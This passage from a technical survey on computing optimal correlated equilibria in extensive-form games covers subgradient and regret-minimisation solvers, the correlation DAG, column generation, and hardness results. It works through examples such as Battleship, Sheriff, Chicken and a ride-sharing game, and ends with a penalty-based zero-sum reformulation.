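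The value is zero if some EFCE has welfare of at least τ, and positive otherwise. In the three-cell Battleship game, where the best EFCE has welfare −13/18, or about −0.72, the value is zero for τ = −0.75 and positive for τ = −0.7. A solver can therefore find the best welfare by trying different thresholds τ. Each threshold needs its own run, which has to be accurate because a plan with a small gap can have higher welfare than any exact EFCE.

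### The subgradient method and its projection problem

The EFCE gap is convex because it is the maximum of many linear functions of ξ, so a solver can lower it by subgradient descent. At each step, one pass up the game tree finds the most profitable trigger and continuation. The coefficients of ξ in that deviation's payoff form a subgradient, a direction in which the gap rises, and the solver subtracts a small multiple of it from the plan ξ.

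Suppose the current plan for the small game always recommends L, c and e. Player 1 can gain 1 by switching to R. The deviation's payoff is 4·ξ[L,e] − 3·ξ[L,c], so a step of size 0.1 lowers ξ[L,e] from 1 to 0.6 and raises ξ[L,c] from 1 to 1.3. The threat against R is now stronger, but the table is no longer a valid plan, because the probabilities in row L don't add up to 1 for either pair of actions, and one exceeds 1.

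The solver therefore has to move back to the nearest valid plan. Farina and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do this, and general projection methods would add a lot of work to every step, so they split the constraints into three groups: those for Player 1's decisions, those for Player 2's decisions, and the rule that no entry is negative.

Each group is easy to satisfy alone. The constraints for Player 2's decisions involve each row separately, so the solver can project all the rows in parallel. If F is the matrix of constraints on a row w, and their right-hand sides are zero, the nearest row that satisfies them is

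w − Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹Fw

The matrix FFᵀ has one row per information set, with nonzero entries only for decisions that directly follow one another or share a last move. If the solver eliminates information sets from the bottom of the game tree upwards, no new nonzero entries appear. The solver can therefore factorise the matrix once and reuse the result in every step.

Satisfying one group of constraints can violate another. In the example, projecting row L gives 1.14 for c, −0.16 for d, 0.79 for e and 0.19 for f. Now c and d add up to about 0.975, as do e and f, which matches the new value of ξ[L,∅]. But this value and the 0 for R no longer add up to 1, which violates the constraint for Player 1's decision. Setting the negative entry for d to zero then violates the constraint on c and d that the projection had just satisfied.

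Farina and colleagues follow a method by Wang and Bertsekas (2013), which projects onto only one group after each step and takes the groups in turn. The plans approach a valid solution but are not valid along the way. No bound on the speed of convergence was known. The method can also handle concave objectives, such as the smaller of the two players' payoffs.

An earlier algorithm by Dudík and Gordon (2009) also covers games with chance moves. It uses a Markov chain to sample from correlation plans, but Farina and colleagues point out that its analysis does not count the time the chain needs to converge.

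They compared the subgradient method with Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, on a machine with 64 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how long each took on two Battleship games to reduce every constraint violation to the stated error or less.

| Relevant pairs | Method | Error 0.1 | Error 0.01 | Error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,241 | Linear program | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
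| 35,241 | Subgradient | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| 3.89 million | Linear program | 3 min 6 s | 3 min 17 s | 3 min 24 s |
| 3.89 million | Subgradient | 8 s | 34 s | 52 s |

On the larger game, the subgradient method was faster than Gurobi at all three error levels, but its advantage shrank as the error decreased. The subgradient method took 6.5 times as long to reach an error of 0.001 as to reach 0.1, while Gurobi took only 10% longer because it spends most of its time preparing the problem.

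The results on Sheriff were similar. With a cargo limit of 10 and five rounds of bargaining, the plan has about 10 million relevant pairs. Gurobi took between 28 and 31 minutes at every accuracy tested. The subgradient method reached an error of 2 in 83 seconds and an error of 0.75 in about five minutes, but it did not reach 0.5 within an hour. Each item is worth 5, so an error of 0.5 is 1% of the value of a full cargo.

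Neither method solved a Battleship game with 111 million relevant pairs. Gurobi ran out of memory after about 50 minutes. The subgradient method took an hour per step, mostly for the projections, and had not reached an error of 0.1 after six hours.

### Regret minimisation for the mediator

Regret minimisation can avoid the projections. The mediator and the deviator play their zero-sum game repeatedly, each using a regret minimiser. Because the game is zero-sum, the solver can average each side's choices separately. The EFCE gap of the mediator's average plan is therefore at most the sum of the two sides' regrets divided by the number of rounds.

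The existing learners from the trigger-regret algorithm can choose the deviator's triggers and continuations. Choosing the mediator's correlation plan is harder because the plan isn't a strategy in a tree. General-purpose regret minimisers would have to compute a projection or solve a linear program over all plans in every round.

CFR works for a single player because a sequence-form strategy can be built from the top down. Each decision takes the probability of the move above it and splits it among its actions. Farina and colleagues generalise this step with an operation they call scaled extension. Given two sets X and Y, and a function h that assigns a nonnegative number to each point of X, it produces the set

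{(x, y) : x ∈ X, y ∈ h(x)·Y}

The function h must be affine, meaning linear plus a constant. In the earlier poker example, X contains the ways to divide probability between betting and not betting, Y contains the ways to divide it between calling and folding after a raise, and h is the probability of a bet. If the player bets with probability 0.5, the extension scales (0.4, 0.6) by 0.5 and appends the entries 0.2 and 0.3. A player's full set of sequence-form strategies is built by a chain of such extensions.

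A learner for X and a learner for Y can together handle the extended set. In each round, the loss (the amount to keep small) is linear, so it has one part for x and one for y:

⟨ℓx, x⟩ + h(x)·⟨ℓy, y⟩

where ⟨ℓ, x⟩ multiplies each entry of x by its loss and adds up the results. Since h(x) is never negative, the y that minimises ⟨ℓy, y⟩ is best whatever x is. The learner for Y can therefore ignore x and use the loss ℓy. The learner for X has to take into account what happens further down, so it uses ℓx plus the amount ⟨ℓy, y⟩ for every unit of h(x).

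If the poker player loses 2 by calling a raise and 1 by folding, the current strategy's expected loss after a raise is 0.4·2 + 0.6·1 = 1.4. The learner at the first decision therefore adds 1.4 to the loss for betting.

The regrets also add up simply. Using a better fixed y in hindsight would have reduced the total of ⟨ℓy, y⟩ by at most the regret of the learner for Y, and h(x) scales this reduction. If h* is the largest value of h, the combined regret satisfies

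R ≤ R_X + h*·R_Y

In a correlation plan, every h(x) is a probability, so h* is at most 1 and the total regret is at most the sum of the small learners' regrets. If the learners use regret matching and the set consists of a player's sequence-form strategies, the algorithm is exactly CFR.

### The order that works and the order that fails

To use scaled extension for the mediator, Farina and colleagues had to build the whole table one step at a time, using only entries already filled in. This is difficult because each entry can appear in several constraints, and the constraints can form cycles. They showed that some constraints are redundant and chose an order for filling in the table that satisfies those constraints automatically.

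For the small game, the order is:

1. Set ξ[∅,∅] to 1.
2. Split it between ξ[L,∅] and ξ[R,∅].
3. Split ξ[L,∅] between c and d and, independently, between e and f. Do the same for ξ[R,∅].
4. Fill in the top row by adding up each column, so that ξ[∅,c] = ξ[L,c] + ξ[R,c], and so on.

In the table above, step 2 gives 0.6 and 0.4. Step 3 fills in rows L and R, and step 4 computes the top row. Adding up is also a scaled extension, in which Y contains only the number 1 and h is the sum.

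Apart from ξ[∅,∅] = 1, the game has 11 constraints, and these steps use nine of them. The other two say that the entries for c and d in the top row add up to 1, and so do those for e and f. Both follow from the rest:

ξ[∅,c] + ξ[∅,d] = (ξ[L,c] + ξ[L,d]) + (ξ[R,c] + ξ[R,d]) = ξ[L,∅] + ξ[R,∅] = 1

Starting with Player 2's decisions doesn't work. Suppose the solver first fills in the top row with 0.5 for each of c, d, e and f, then splits each column between L and R independently. It might put 0.4 in row L for c and d, but 0.1 for e and f. In row L, the entries for c and d then add up to 0.8, and those for e and f add up to 0.2. Both sums must equal ξ[L,∅], so the solver can't split the columns independently.

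The order that works starts with the player who has only one decision to make at that point. Starting with Player 2 fails because Player 2 has two decisions there. Both orders would fail if both players had two connected decisions at the same point, but Farina and colleagues proved that this never happens in a two-player game without chance moves.

To see why, suppose that each player has two different decisions that directly follow the same move of their own, and that each of Player 1's decisions is connected to a different one of Player 2's. The paths to Player 1's two decisions must separate at a move by Player 2, because both decisions follow the same last move by Player 1. Neither of Player 2's decisions can come after this fork, because one decision's history would then include a move at the fork that the other's does not. Both of Player 2's decisions must therefore lie on the common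 path down to the fork, so one comes before the other, which contradicts the assumption that they directly follow the same move.

The paths can separate at a chance move. The signalling game has this problem, since the sender has one decision for each type, the receiver has one for each signal, and all these decisions are connected.

For larger games, a recursive procedure finds the order. For each relevant pair, it picks a player with at most one next decision connected to a next decision of the other player. It splits the pair's entry among the actions at each of that player's next decisions, then calls itself on the resulting pairs. It then fills in the other player's later entries, adding up where the two players' decisions are connected and splitting where they are not. Every call fills in at least one new entry, so the procedure takes polynomial time. A solver needs to run it only once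 per game.

### One round in the small game

Each split in the order has its own small learner. The small game has five learners, one for the split between L and R and four for Player 2's choices in rows L and R. In each round, the solver works forwards through the order to build the plan, then backwards to distribute the losses.

Suppose all five learners start at 50:50. Each entry of the plan for L with one of Player 2's moves is then 0.25. If the deviator tells Player 1 to switch to R after hearing L, the deviator earns 4·ξ[L,e] − 3·ξ[L,c], which is the mediator's loss. Working backwards:

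- The top row has no losses of its own. If it had any, the solver would add the loss for ξ[∅,c], for example, to those for both ξ[L,c] and ξ[R,c].
- In row L, c has a loss of −3 and d has 0, so the average is −1.5. The learner moves towards c.
- Also in row L, e has a loss of 4 and f has 0, with an average of 2. The learner moves towards f.
- The learner for L and R sees a loss of −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 for L and 0 for R, so it moves towards R.

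With regret matching, the next plan always recommends R. If the mediator did draw L again, it would combine L with c and f. The learners in row L improve even when the plan gives L zero probability, just as CFR's learners improve at decision points that the player currently avoids.

Every plan this method produces is valid, and each round takes time proportional to the number of relevant pairs. The method has no step size to tune if its small learners use regret matching or regret matching plus.

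### Battleship on a 16-gigabyte machine

Farina and colleagues tested the regret minimiser on three Battleship games with a 3×2 board and one ship per player. They used regret matching plus, updated the two sides in turn, and gave later rounds more weight in the average. All three methods ran on a machine with eight cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Game | Shots per player | Ship length | Player 1's sequences | Player 2's sequences | Relevant pairs |
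|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 1 | 15,000 | 47,000 | 3.89 million |
| Medium | 4 | 1 | 145,000 | 306,000 | 26.4 million |
| Large | 4 | 2 | 970,000 | 2.27 million | 111 million |

Gurobi solved only the small game. On the other two, the operating system stopped it for requesting too much memory. The large game needs more than 500 gigabytes.

The subgradient method solved the small and medium games, but only after careful tuning of its step size for each game, to 0.001 for the small one and 0.000001 for the medium one. On the large game, each step took over an hour.

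The regret minimiser ran on all three games. Finding the order took 2, 6 and 40 seconds with eight threads, and the solver never used more than 2 gigabytes of memory. For the large game, that is at most about 18 bytes per relevant pair, enough for two double-precision numbers.

Solving the linear program is still the better choice for high precision when the program fits in memory. On the small game, Gurobi was fastest with a barrier method, which uses curvature as well as slope. This method spent a long time at the start reordering variables and factorising the constraints, but its error then fell much faster than the regret minimiser's.

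Farina and colleagues call their algorithm "the only viable option" for larger problems. Among the three methods they compared on this machine, this is true, but the evidence comes from a single family of games. Their plots show how much players could gain by deviating, but they don't show the welfare of the plans. The experiments therefore measure how quickly the methods find an EFCE, not how much longer a search for the best one would take.

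## What changes with chance moves or more than two players?

In a game with chance moves, a mediator can still use a correlation plan, which has one entry for each relevant pair of sequences. But a table of such entries can now satisfy every consistency constraint without coming from any distribution over joint plans.

A small card game shows how this happens. Chance deals each of two players a card, 0 or 1, with all four deals equally likely. Each player sees only their own card and picks heads (H) or tails (T). If both hold a 1, each earns 1 when their picks differ. After any other deal, each earns 1 when their picks match. Otherwise they get nothing.

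No joint plan wins on all four deals. To win on the three deals where the players must match, a plan has to recommend the same side to both players for both cards, so it loses when both hold a 1. Always picking heads wins on three deals, so the best EFCE gives each player an expected payoff of 3/4.

The supposed probabilities in the next table would nevertheless give a win every time. Each entry is the probability that the mediator recommends the row's pick to Player 1 and the column's pick to Player 2.

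| Player 1 / Player 2 | Card 0: H | Card 0: T | Card 1: H | Card 1: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 0: H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Card 0: T | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Card 1: H | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Card 1: T | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each pick has a total probability of 1/2 whichever card the other player holds, so the consistency constraints hold. Neither player can gain by disobeying, because both already earn the maximum. The linear program for games without chance moves would therefore return a welfare of 2, although no mediator can achieve more than 1.5.

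Each entry links one decision of Player 1 to one decision of Player 2, and here the links form a loop through all four decisions. Each link can be satisfied alone, but no single draw of four picks satisfies them all. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) proves that the constraints describe exactly the genuine plans if and only if every corner of the polytope they define has only zeros and ones as entries. The table above is a corner with entries of 1/2.

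More constraints would remove the false plans, but *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* showed that a polynomial number can't be enough in general unless P = NP.

### A game that solves logic puzzles

The proof that finding an optimal EFCE is NP-hard uses a game built from a logical formula. The formula is a list of m clauses such as "x or not y or z". Deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause is an NP-complete problem called satisfiability.

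1. Chance picks one of the m clauses at random and shows it to Player 1.
2. Player 1 names one term of the clause, such as "not y".
3. Player 2 learns only which variable it contains, here y, and answers true or false.
4. Both players earn 1 if the answer makes the term true, and 0 otherwise.

A pure strategy for Player 2 gives every variable a value. If these values satisfy the formula, Player 1 can always name a true term, and both players always earn 1. Neither player can earn more, so this plan is an EFCE with welfare 2. If no values satisfy the formula, every joint plan fails on at least one clause, and welfare is at most 2(1 − 1/m). An algorithm that finds an EFCE with the highest welfare therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution. The argument also works for the other correlated concepts, because the plan with welfare 2 is a Nash equilibrium.

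The polynomial-size linear program fails on these games because it returns a welfare of 2 for every formula whose clauses each contain at least two different variables. It can reach this value with a false table in which Player 1 names each term equally often and Player 2 answers true half the time, but Player 2's answer always fits the term Player 1 named.

Finding a nearly optimal equilibrium is also hard, because the best payoff in this game is the largest fraction of clauses that any choice of values can satisfy, and that fraction is hard to approximate closely.

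A third player can replace chance. Player 3 picks the clause and loses 1 whenever the other two succeed, so total welfare is the probability of success. If the formula has a solution, the winning plan has welfare 1, and Player 3 can't gain by picking another clause. If it has no solution, Player 3 can ignore the mediator and pick one of the m clauses at random, which makes the others fail with probability at least 1/m. Welfare in any EFCE is then at most 1 − 1/m. The problem is therefore hard for three players even without chance moves.

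### How hard is it to beat a given value?

NP-hardness is only a lower bound on difficulty. In their 2025 classification, Cheval and colleagues asked exactly how hard it is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with welfare above a given threshold. The table shows their results and earlier ones they collected.

| Concept | Two players, no chance moves | Any number of players, with chance moves |
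|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| NFCE | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard, later EXPTIME-hard |
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Agent-form correlated equilibrium | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Solutions can be checked here because the incentive conditions and the welfare of an EFCE depend on only polynomially many probabilities. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most one more joint plan than there are probabilities can reproduce all of them. A short list of joint plans with their weights is therefore enough to prove that a good EFCE exists.

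This doesn't work for the NFCE, which has a separate set of conditions for each strategy a player might be recommended. Cheval and colleagues built games of polynomial size in which every optimal NFCE mixes exponentially many joint plans. Their later PPAD result implies that every game also has an NFCE that mixes only polynomially many, but that NFCE need not be optimal.

In one-shot games given as payoff tables, the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find and the best Nash equilibrium is hard to find. In game trees, by contrast, finding the best NFCE is at least as hard as finding the best Nash equilibrium, and strictly harder unless the complexity classes ∃ℝ and PSPACE are equal. ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. PSPACE, which contains ∃ℝ, is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial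 amount of memory.

Cheval and colleagues report that their co-author Horn raised the lower bound for NFCE to EXPTIME-hardness in 2026. This matches the obvious algorithm, which writes out the exponentially large payoff table and solves a linear program. It also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P and NP differ, because some problems in EXPTIME provably need more than polynomial time. The result covers games with chance moves. Cheval and colleagues had also claimed PSPACE-hardness for games without chance moves, but withdrew that claim when they found that the construction didn't support it.

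### Triangle-free games

These results concern the worst case, and many games with chance moves are easier. Farina and Sandholm found a condition, triangle-freeness, under which the polynomial-size linear program still correctly computes the best EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE.

A triangle consists of two decision points of Player 1 and two of Player 2. Each player's two decision points must directly follow the same move by that player, or both come before any of that player's moves. At least three of the four pairs made of one decision point from each player must also be connected, meaning that some path through the game tree passes through both. A game with no triangle is triangle-free.

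Suppose that chance flips a coin, Player 1 sees the result and moves left or right, and then Player 2 moves left or right. Whether this game has a triangle depends on what Player 2 sees:

- If Player 2 sees the coin but not Player 1's move, each player has one decision for heads and one for tails. Only the two heads decisions and the two tails decisions are connected, so the game is triangle-free.
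- If Player 2 sees neither, Player 2 has a single decision point. The game is triangle-free even though the coin is private.
- If Player 2 sees Player 1's move but not the coin, all four pairs are connected, and the game has a triangle. The signalling game of von Stengel and Forges has this form.

Every two-player game in which both players see all the chance moves is triangle-free, because decisions after different public outcomes are never connected. Whether a game is triangle-free can be checked in polynomial time.

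In a triangle-free game, whenever two decisions are connected, at least one of them has no other connected partner at that point. The solver can therefore build the plan with scaled extensions, as in games without chance moves, although choosing the order is more complicated. This construction also proves that the plan is genuine. At a corner of the polytope, each split puts all its weight on one action, so the corner contains only zeros and ones and is a pure joint plan.

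Triangle-freeness is sufficient but not necessary. If exactly three of the four pairs are connected, the game has a triangle, but the links form a chain. When each player makes only one move, the mediator can then draw the four recommendations in order along the chain, so any consistent table comes from an actual joint distribution over them.

Farina and Sandholm tested their method on Goofspiel, where chance reveals the prizes publicly. With five ranks, the game has 1.2 million information sets and 36 million relevant pairs. Finding the order took 44 seconds on one thread. Gurobi then used about 200 gigabytes of memory, took 90 minutes to prepare the problem and needed over 20 minutes for each step of its barrier method. The regret minimiser took about 6 seconds per step and reduced the constraint violations to 0.01 in 4 minutes and to 0.001 in 12 minutes.

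### A mediator that has to forget

Games with triangles need a different approach. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2022) treats the mediator as an extra player in an enlarged game. When the game reaches an information set, the mediator chooses what to recommend there, and the player then decides whether to obey. For an EFCE, each position in the enlarged game records the position in the original game and which trigger, if any, has gone off. The mediator's plan is an equilibrium if obeying is a best reply for every player.

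The enlarged game is only polynomially larger than the original, and its incentive conditions form a small linear program, but the mediator's strategies are hard to describe because the mediator must have imperfect recall. When it advises Player 2, it must forget what it learned while advising Player 1, or its advice would leak information. In the card game, a mediator who remembered both cards could win on every deal, but an EFCE mediator must choose Player 2's pick using only Player 2's card.

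Zhang and colleagues replace this forgetful player with one who remembers everything but makes several choices at once. They group together positions at the same depth if the mediator's plan can reach them and some information set, now or later, lies ahead of both. The mediator can't rely on telling such positions apart. The new game then proceeds in rounds:

1. The mediator faces a group of positions and picks one action for every information set in it.
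2. The game moves to all the positions that those choices allow.
3. These positions split into new groups. The mediator learns which group it is in and never has to forget it.

Different histories can lead to the same group, so the result is a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way steps without cycles) instead of a tree. Zhang and colleagues call it the correlation DAG. A randomised plan is a flow of probability through this graph, and linear constraints describe these flows exactly.

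In the card game, all four deals start in one group, so the mediator chooses picks for both of Player 1's cards together, which gives four options. After that, only Player 2's card matters, and the positions split into one group per card. If Player 2 had ten possible cards instead of two, there would be 4,096 joint plans, but the graph would need only 4 choices for Player 1 and 4·10·2 = 80 for Player 2. If Player 1 had ten possible cards, the first step alone would have 1,024 choices.

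The size therefore depends mainly on how much private information is in play at once. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the information complexity k. They group positions linked by some player's private information and, for each group, list the latest information set that each player has reached at each position. The largest number of different information sets on any list is k. In the original card game k is 3, because a group that Player 2 faces contains both of Player 1's cards and one of Player 2's.

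Let b be the largest number of actions at a decision and d the depth of the tree. Up to factors polynomial in the size of the game, the linear program has at most this size:

| Concept | Size | b = 2, d = 10, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | (b + 1)^k | 729 |
| EFCCE | (b + d − 1)^k | 1.8 million |
| EFCE | (bd)^k | 64 million |

Each base is the number of possible cases for each of the k information sets. Under an NFCCE, either the plan doesn't lead to the information set or it recommends one of b actions there. Under an EFCCE, the player may also have stopped obeying at an earlier decision, and the plan must cover each decision where that could have happened. Under an EFCE, the plan must also cover each action that the mediator might have recommended at that earlier decision.

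If all the players' moves are public, as in poker, the bounds for NFCCE and EFCCE improve to 3^k and d^k, regardless of the number of actions. If chance gives each of two players one of two private types and everything afterwards is public, then k is 4 and the best EFCE can be found in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues believe theirs is the first polynomial-time algorithm even for this simple setting.

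### Why the coarse normal-form concept is easier

The exponential part of the bound depends on the game's depth for EFCCE and EFCE, but not for NFCCE. Zhang and colleagues proved that this gap is real, under the standard assumption that no algorithm solves the clique problem in time f(k) times a polynomial, for any function f. The clique problem is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another.

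The reduction encodes the clique problem in a two-player game. Chance privately gives Player 1 one of k slots. Player 1 then goes through the vertices of the graph one by one and can end the game by stopping at any of them. If Player 1 never stops, Player 2 gets a slot and does the same. A pure joint plan thus assigns each player one vertex for every slot. An objective can reward plans in which the players choose the same vertex for the same slot and adjacent vertices for different slots. A plan gets a perfect score only if the graph has a clique of size k.

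This objective compares the two players' stopping points, even though the game ends before Player 2 moves if Player 1 follows advice to stop. An EFCE plan must specify both points because Player 1 might be told to stop but continue anyway. An NFCCE plan doesn't need this comparison because a player who deviates does so before receiving any advice.

The theorem covers arbitrary linear objectives over the plans, including ones that reward what would happen after a deviation. An ordinary objective such as welfare depends only on how the game ends, so an algorithm could in principle find the best EFCE without handling the harder objectives, but Zhang and colleagues know of no technique that does this.

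### Three players in practice

The correlation DAG gave the first optimal equilibria for sizeable three-player games. All the games tested are constant-sum, so Zhang and colleagues maximised each player's payoff separately instead of welfare. In a three-player Leduc game with 8,762 leaves and k = 6, computing the optimal NFCCE took 2 seconds, the optimal EFCCE 35 seconds and the optimal EFCE 51 seconds. Player 1's highest equilibrium payoff was 2.45, 1.30 and 0.88 respectively, so the stricter concepts left a mediator much less room to favour one player.

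Private information affects the computation more than tree size does. Zhang and colleagues solved two versions of a bridge endgame with three cards per hand. In one, the players know only that the deal is one of 50, so the game has 10,300 leaves and k = 15. In the other, all the cards are visible, and the game has 379,008 leaves but k = 3. The game with fewer leaves had a graph about 23 times as large, with 155 million edges, and took about 90 seconds to solve, compared with 17 seconds for the other.

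### Adding one joint plan at a time

When k is large, the graph no longer fits in memory. Column generation avoids describing all the plans by keeping a short list and extending it only when a new plan would help:

1. A linear program, the master problem, finds the best mixture of the listed plans that satisfies the incentive conditions. If no mixture does, it finds the one with the smallest violation.
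2. The solution puts a price on each incentive condition, which measures how much the objective would improve if the condition were slightly looser.
3. A second problem, the pricing problem, finds the joint plan with the highest welfare after subtracting the priced gains from disobeying.
4. If that plan improves the mixture, it joins the list and the process repeats. Otherwise, the current mixture is optimal.

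In the small game in which Player 1 chooses L or R, suppose the list contains only the plan that recommends L, c and e. Player 1 would switch to R, so no mixture of listed plans is an equilibrium. The pricing step then finds the plan that recommends L, c and f. With this plan on the list, the master problem reaches the best welfare, 6, and the algorithm stops.

The pricing problem is NP-hard in general, so solvers treat it as an integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only one player's sequences need whole-number variables, and the other player can randomise freely. If Player 1's own moves all have probability 0 or 1, each entry of a consistent table is either zero or equal to Player 2's own probability of making the move in that column, so the table is genuine. This restriction excludes the false table of the card game, where every pick has probability 1/2. It doesn't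 exclude any good equilibrium, because every genuine plan is a mixture of plans that satisfy it.

An earlier, one-sided version by Farina and colleagues (2021), designed for games between teams, fixes in advance which player uses pure strategies. The master problem can only change the other player's reply to each strategy on the list. Zhang and colleagues' two-sided version saves a strategy for each player whenever it adds a plan, so the master problem can keep either player's strategy and choose a new reply for the other. The same list therefore covers more plans, and the solver usually needs fewer rounds of pricing.

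Zhang and colleagues designed a ride-sharing game to test the methods on a game with triangles. Two drivers start at random places on a road map and race to pick up passengers. The first to reach a passenger earns the reward, and neither does if they arrive together. Drivers see each other only when they are at the same or neighbouring places. The mediator is a platform that suggests the next road to each driver.

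The table gives the time to find the best EFCE using 4 threads and 64 gigabytes of memory, with a six-hour limit. "Polynomial program" means the linear program that is correct only when the consistency constraints are enough.

| Game | Leaves | k | Polynomial program | One-sided | Two-sided | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 2×2, 2 shots | 1,072 | 8 | 0.3 s | 37 min | 2 min | 0.2 s |
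| Battleship, 3×2, 3 shots | 191,916 | 12 | Out of memory | Over 6 h | Out of memory | 1 min 55 s |
| Battleship, 3×2, 4 shots | 969,516 | 12 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory | 57 min |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 3, 3 rounds | 5,632 | 12 | 6 s | Over 6 h | Over 6 h | 2 s |
| Ride-sharing, 2 steps | 484 | 15 | Incorrect | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Ride-sharing, 3 steps | 4,096 | 44 | Incorrect | Over 6 h | 6 min 35 s | Out of memory |

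The DAG was fastest for every game in the table except the last, where it ran out of memory for all three solution concepts. Two-sided column generation found the best EFCE in that game in under seven minutes, but it was far slower than the DAG on Battleship and Sheriff. A solver can compute k with little computation before choosing a method.

The comparison slightly favours the DAG, because Zhang and colleagues ran the DAG with and without Gurobi's automatic simplification and reported the shorter time. In earlier tests by Farina and colleagues, Gurobi solved the polynomial program for three-shot Battleship on a 16-gigabyte machine, so its failure here may be partly due to the settings.

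In the larger ride-sharing game, the best welfare was 10.96 for an NFCCE, 10.82 for an EFCCE and 10.79 for an EFCE. The best EFCE therefore has only 0.3% less welfare than the best EFCCE, but it is much harder to compute. One-sided column generation found the best NFCCE in under 3 seconds and the best EFCCE in under 2 minutes, but couldn't find the best EFCE in six hours.

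## Can the search for the best equilibrium be turned into a zero-sum game?

Linear programs and column generation treat the incentive conditions as constraints that the mediator's plan has to satisfy. A solver can instead let the mediator violate them and penalise it for doing so. An opponent determines the penalty by looking for profitable deviations, so the mediator and the opponent play a two-player zero-sum game. CFR and other solvers for such games can then find optimal equilibria, with any number of players in the original game.

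### The mediator as a player

Zhang and Sandholm laid the groundwork with the mediator-augmented game, which adds the mediator to the original game as another player. At each decision point, the player whose turn it is may send the mediator a message, the mediator recommends an action, and the player then chooses freely. Each ordinary player has a direct strategy, which is to report honestly and follow the mediator's recommendations. A mediator's plan is an equilibrium if the direct strategy is a best reply for every player when all the others use it.

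This condition covers only deviations by a single player, so the augmented game needs no positions in which two players have deviated. The number of positions is therefore at most about the number of nodes in the original game times the number of sequences.

Changing what the mediator remembers and what players may report gives different equilibrium concepts.

| Concept | What the mediator remembers | What players can report | Finding the best one |
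|---|---|---|---|
| EFCE | Only the current player's history | The truth or nothing | NP-hard |
| Full-certification equilibrium | All reports | The truth or nothing | Polynomial time |
| Communication equilibrium | All reports | Anything, including lies | Polynomial time |

A mediator who remembers every report has perfect recall, so the sequence form describes its plans compactly and a linear program finds the best one. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that, within this family of concepts, the search is hard for EFCE because the mediator must forget some reports.

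The optimisation problem has the same form for every concept in the table. Let W(μ) be the objective, such as welfare, when the mediator uses plan μ and every player plays the direct strategy. Let gᵢ(μ, xᵢ) be what player i gains by playing xᵢ instead. The mediator maximises W(μ) subject to gᵢ(μ, xᵢ) ≤ 0 for every player i and every strategy xᵢ. Both W and gᵢ are linear in μ, and gᵢ is affine in xᵢ.

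### A fixed price for disobedience

In their 2023 work on computing optimal equilibria by learning, Zhang and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty. For a fixed multiplier λ, the problem becomes

max over μ, min over x₁, …, xₙ of W(μ) − λ·Σ gᵢ(μ, xᵢ)

The minimising side can always choose the direct strategies, which gain nothing, so the penalty is never negative when it plays its best choice. At an equilibrium the penalty is zero for every λ. The penalised optimum is therefore at least the value of the best equilibrium, and it is higher if λ is too small to make the mediator choose an equilibrium.

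In the game of Chicken, the best correlated equilibrium is worth 10.5 to the two drivers together. Suppose that the mediator recommends each of the two unequal outcomes with probability p, and (C, C) otherwise. Welfare is 12 − 6p. A driver who hears C and dares gains 1 if the other driver also heard C, and loses 2 if the other heard D. The average gain is (1 − 2p) − 2p = 1 − 4p, if this is positive. The mediator's score is therefore

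12 − 6p − 2λ·max(0, 1 − 4p)

For p below 1/4, a small increase in p lowers welfare by 6 per unit and lowers the penalties by 8λ per unit. These effects cancel at λ = 0.75.

| λ | Mediator's best p | Score | Each driver's gain from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.75 | Anything from 0 to 1/4 | 10.5 | Between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 10.5 | 0 |

With λ = 0.5, the mediator always recommends (C, C). This plan scores 11, a welfare of 12 minus a penalty of 1, even though either driver would disobey it. At λ = 0.75, the penalised optimum falls to the correct value, but some of the plans that reach it are not equilibria. Above 0.75, the only optimal plan is the true equilibrium.

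Zhang and colleagues proved that every game has a finite critical multiplier λ*, and that for any λ above it the penalised problem has exactly the same solutions as the original one. The critical multiplier is the rate at which the mediator's best objective value rises as players are allowed to gain more by disobeying. If the mediator could let each driver gain a small amount ε by disobeying, the best joint payoff would rise by 1.5ε, or 0.75ε per driver. No polynomial bound on λ* is known to hold in general. Its size also depends on the units, so halving the players' payoffs without changing the mediator's objective doubles it.

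If none of n players can gain more than ε by deviating from an approximate equilibrium, its objective can exceed that of the best exact equilibrium by up to nλ*ε. In Chicken, a plan with a gap of 0.1 can be worth 10.65. In a game where λ* is 1,000, the error from the same gap could be in the hundreds. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues list optimal values only for games that a linear program solved exactly.

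### One hidden deviator

For a fixed λ, the penalised problem is an ordinary zero-sum game between the mediator and a single deviator:

1. Chance flips a fair coin to decide whether there is a deviator. If there is, chance picks at random which player the deviator replaces. The deviator learns the result and the mediator does not.
2. The mediator gives its advice as usual. Everybody obeys except the deviator.
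3. Without a deviator, the mediator receives 2W + 2λ·Σuᵢ. If the deviator replaced player i, the mediator loses 2λn·uᵢ, where n is the number of players.

The factors 2 and n cancel the probabilities of the chance moves, so the mediator's average payoff is W minus λ times the total gain from deviating.

In Chicken with λ = 0.75, the mediator receives 3.5 times the joint payoff if there is no deviator and loses 3 times the deviator's payoff if there is one.

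- If the mediator recommends (C, C), it gets 3.5·12 = 42 without a deviator and −3·7 = −21 with one. The average is 10.5.
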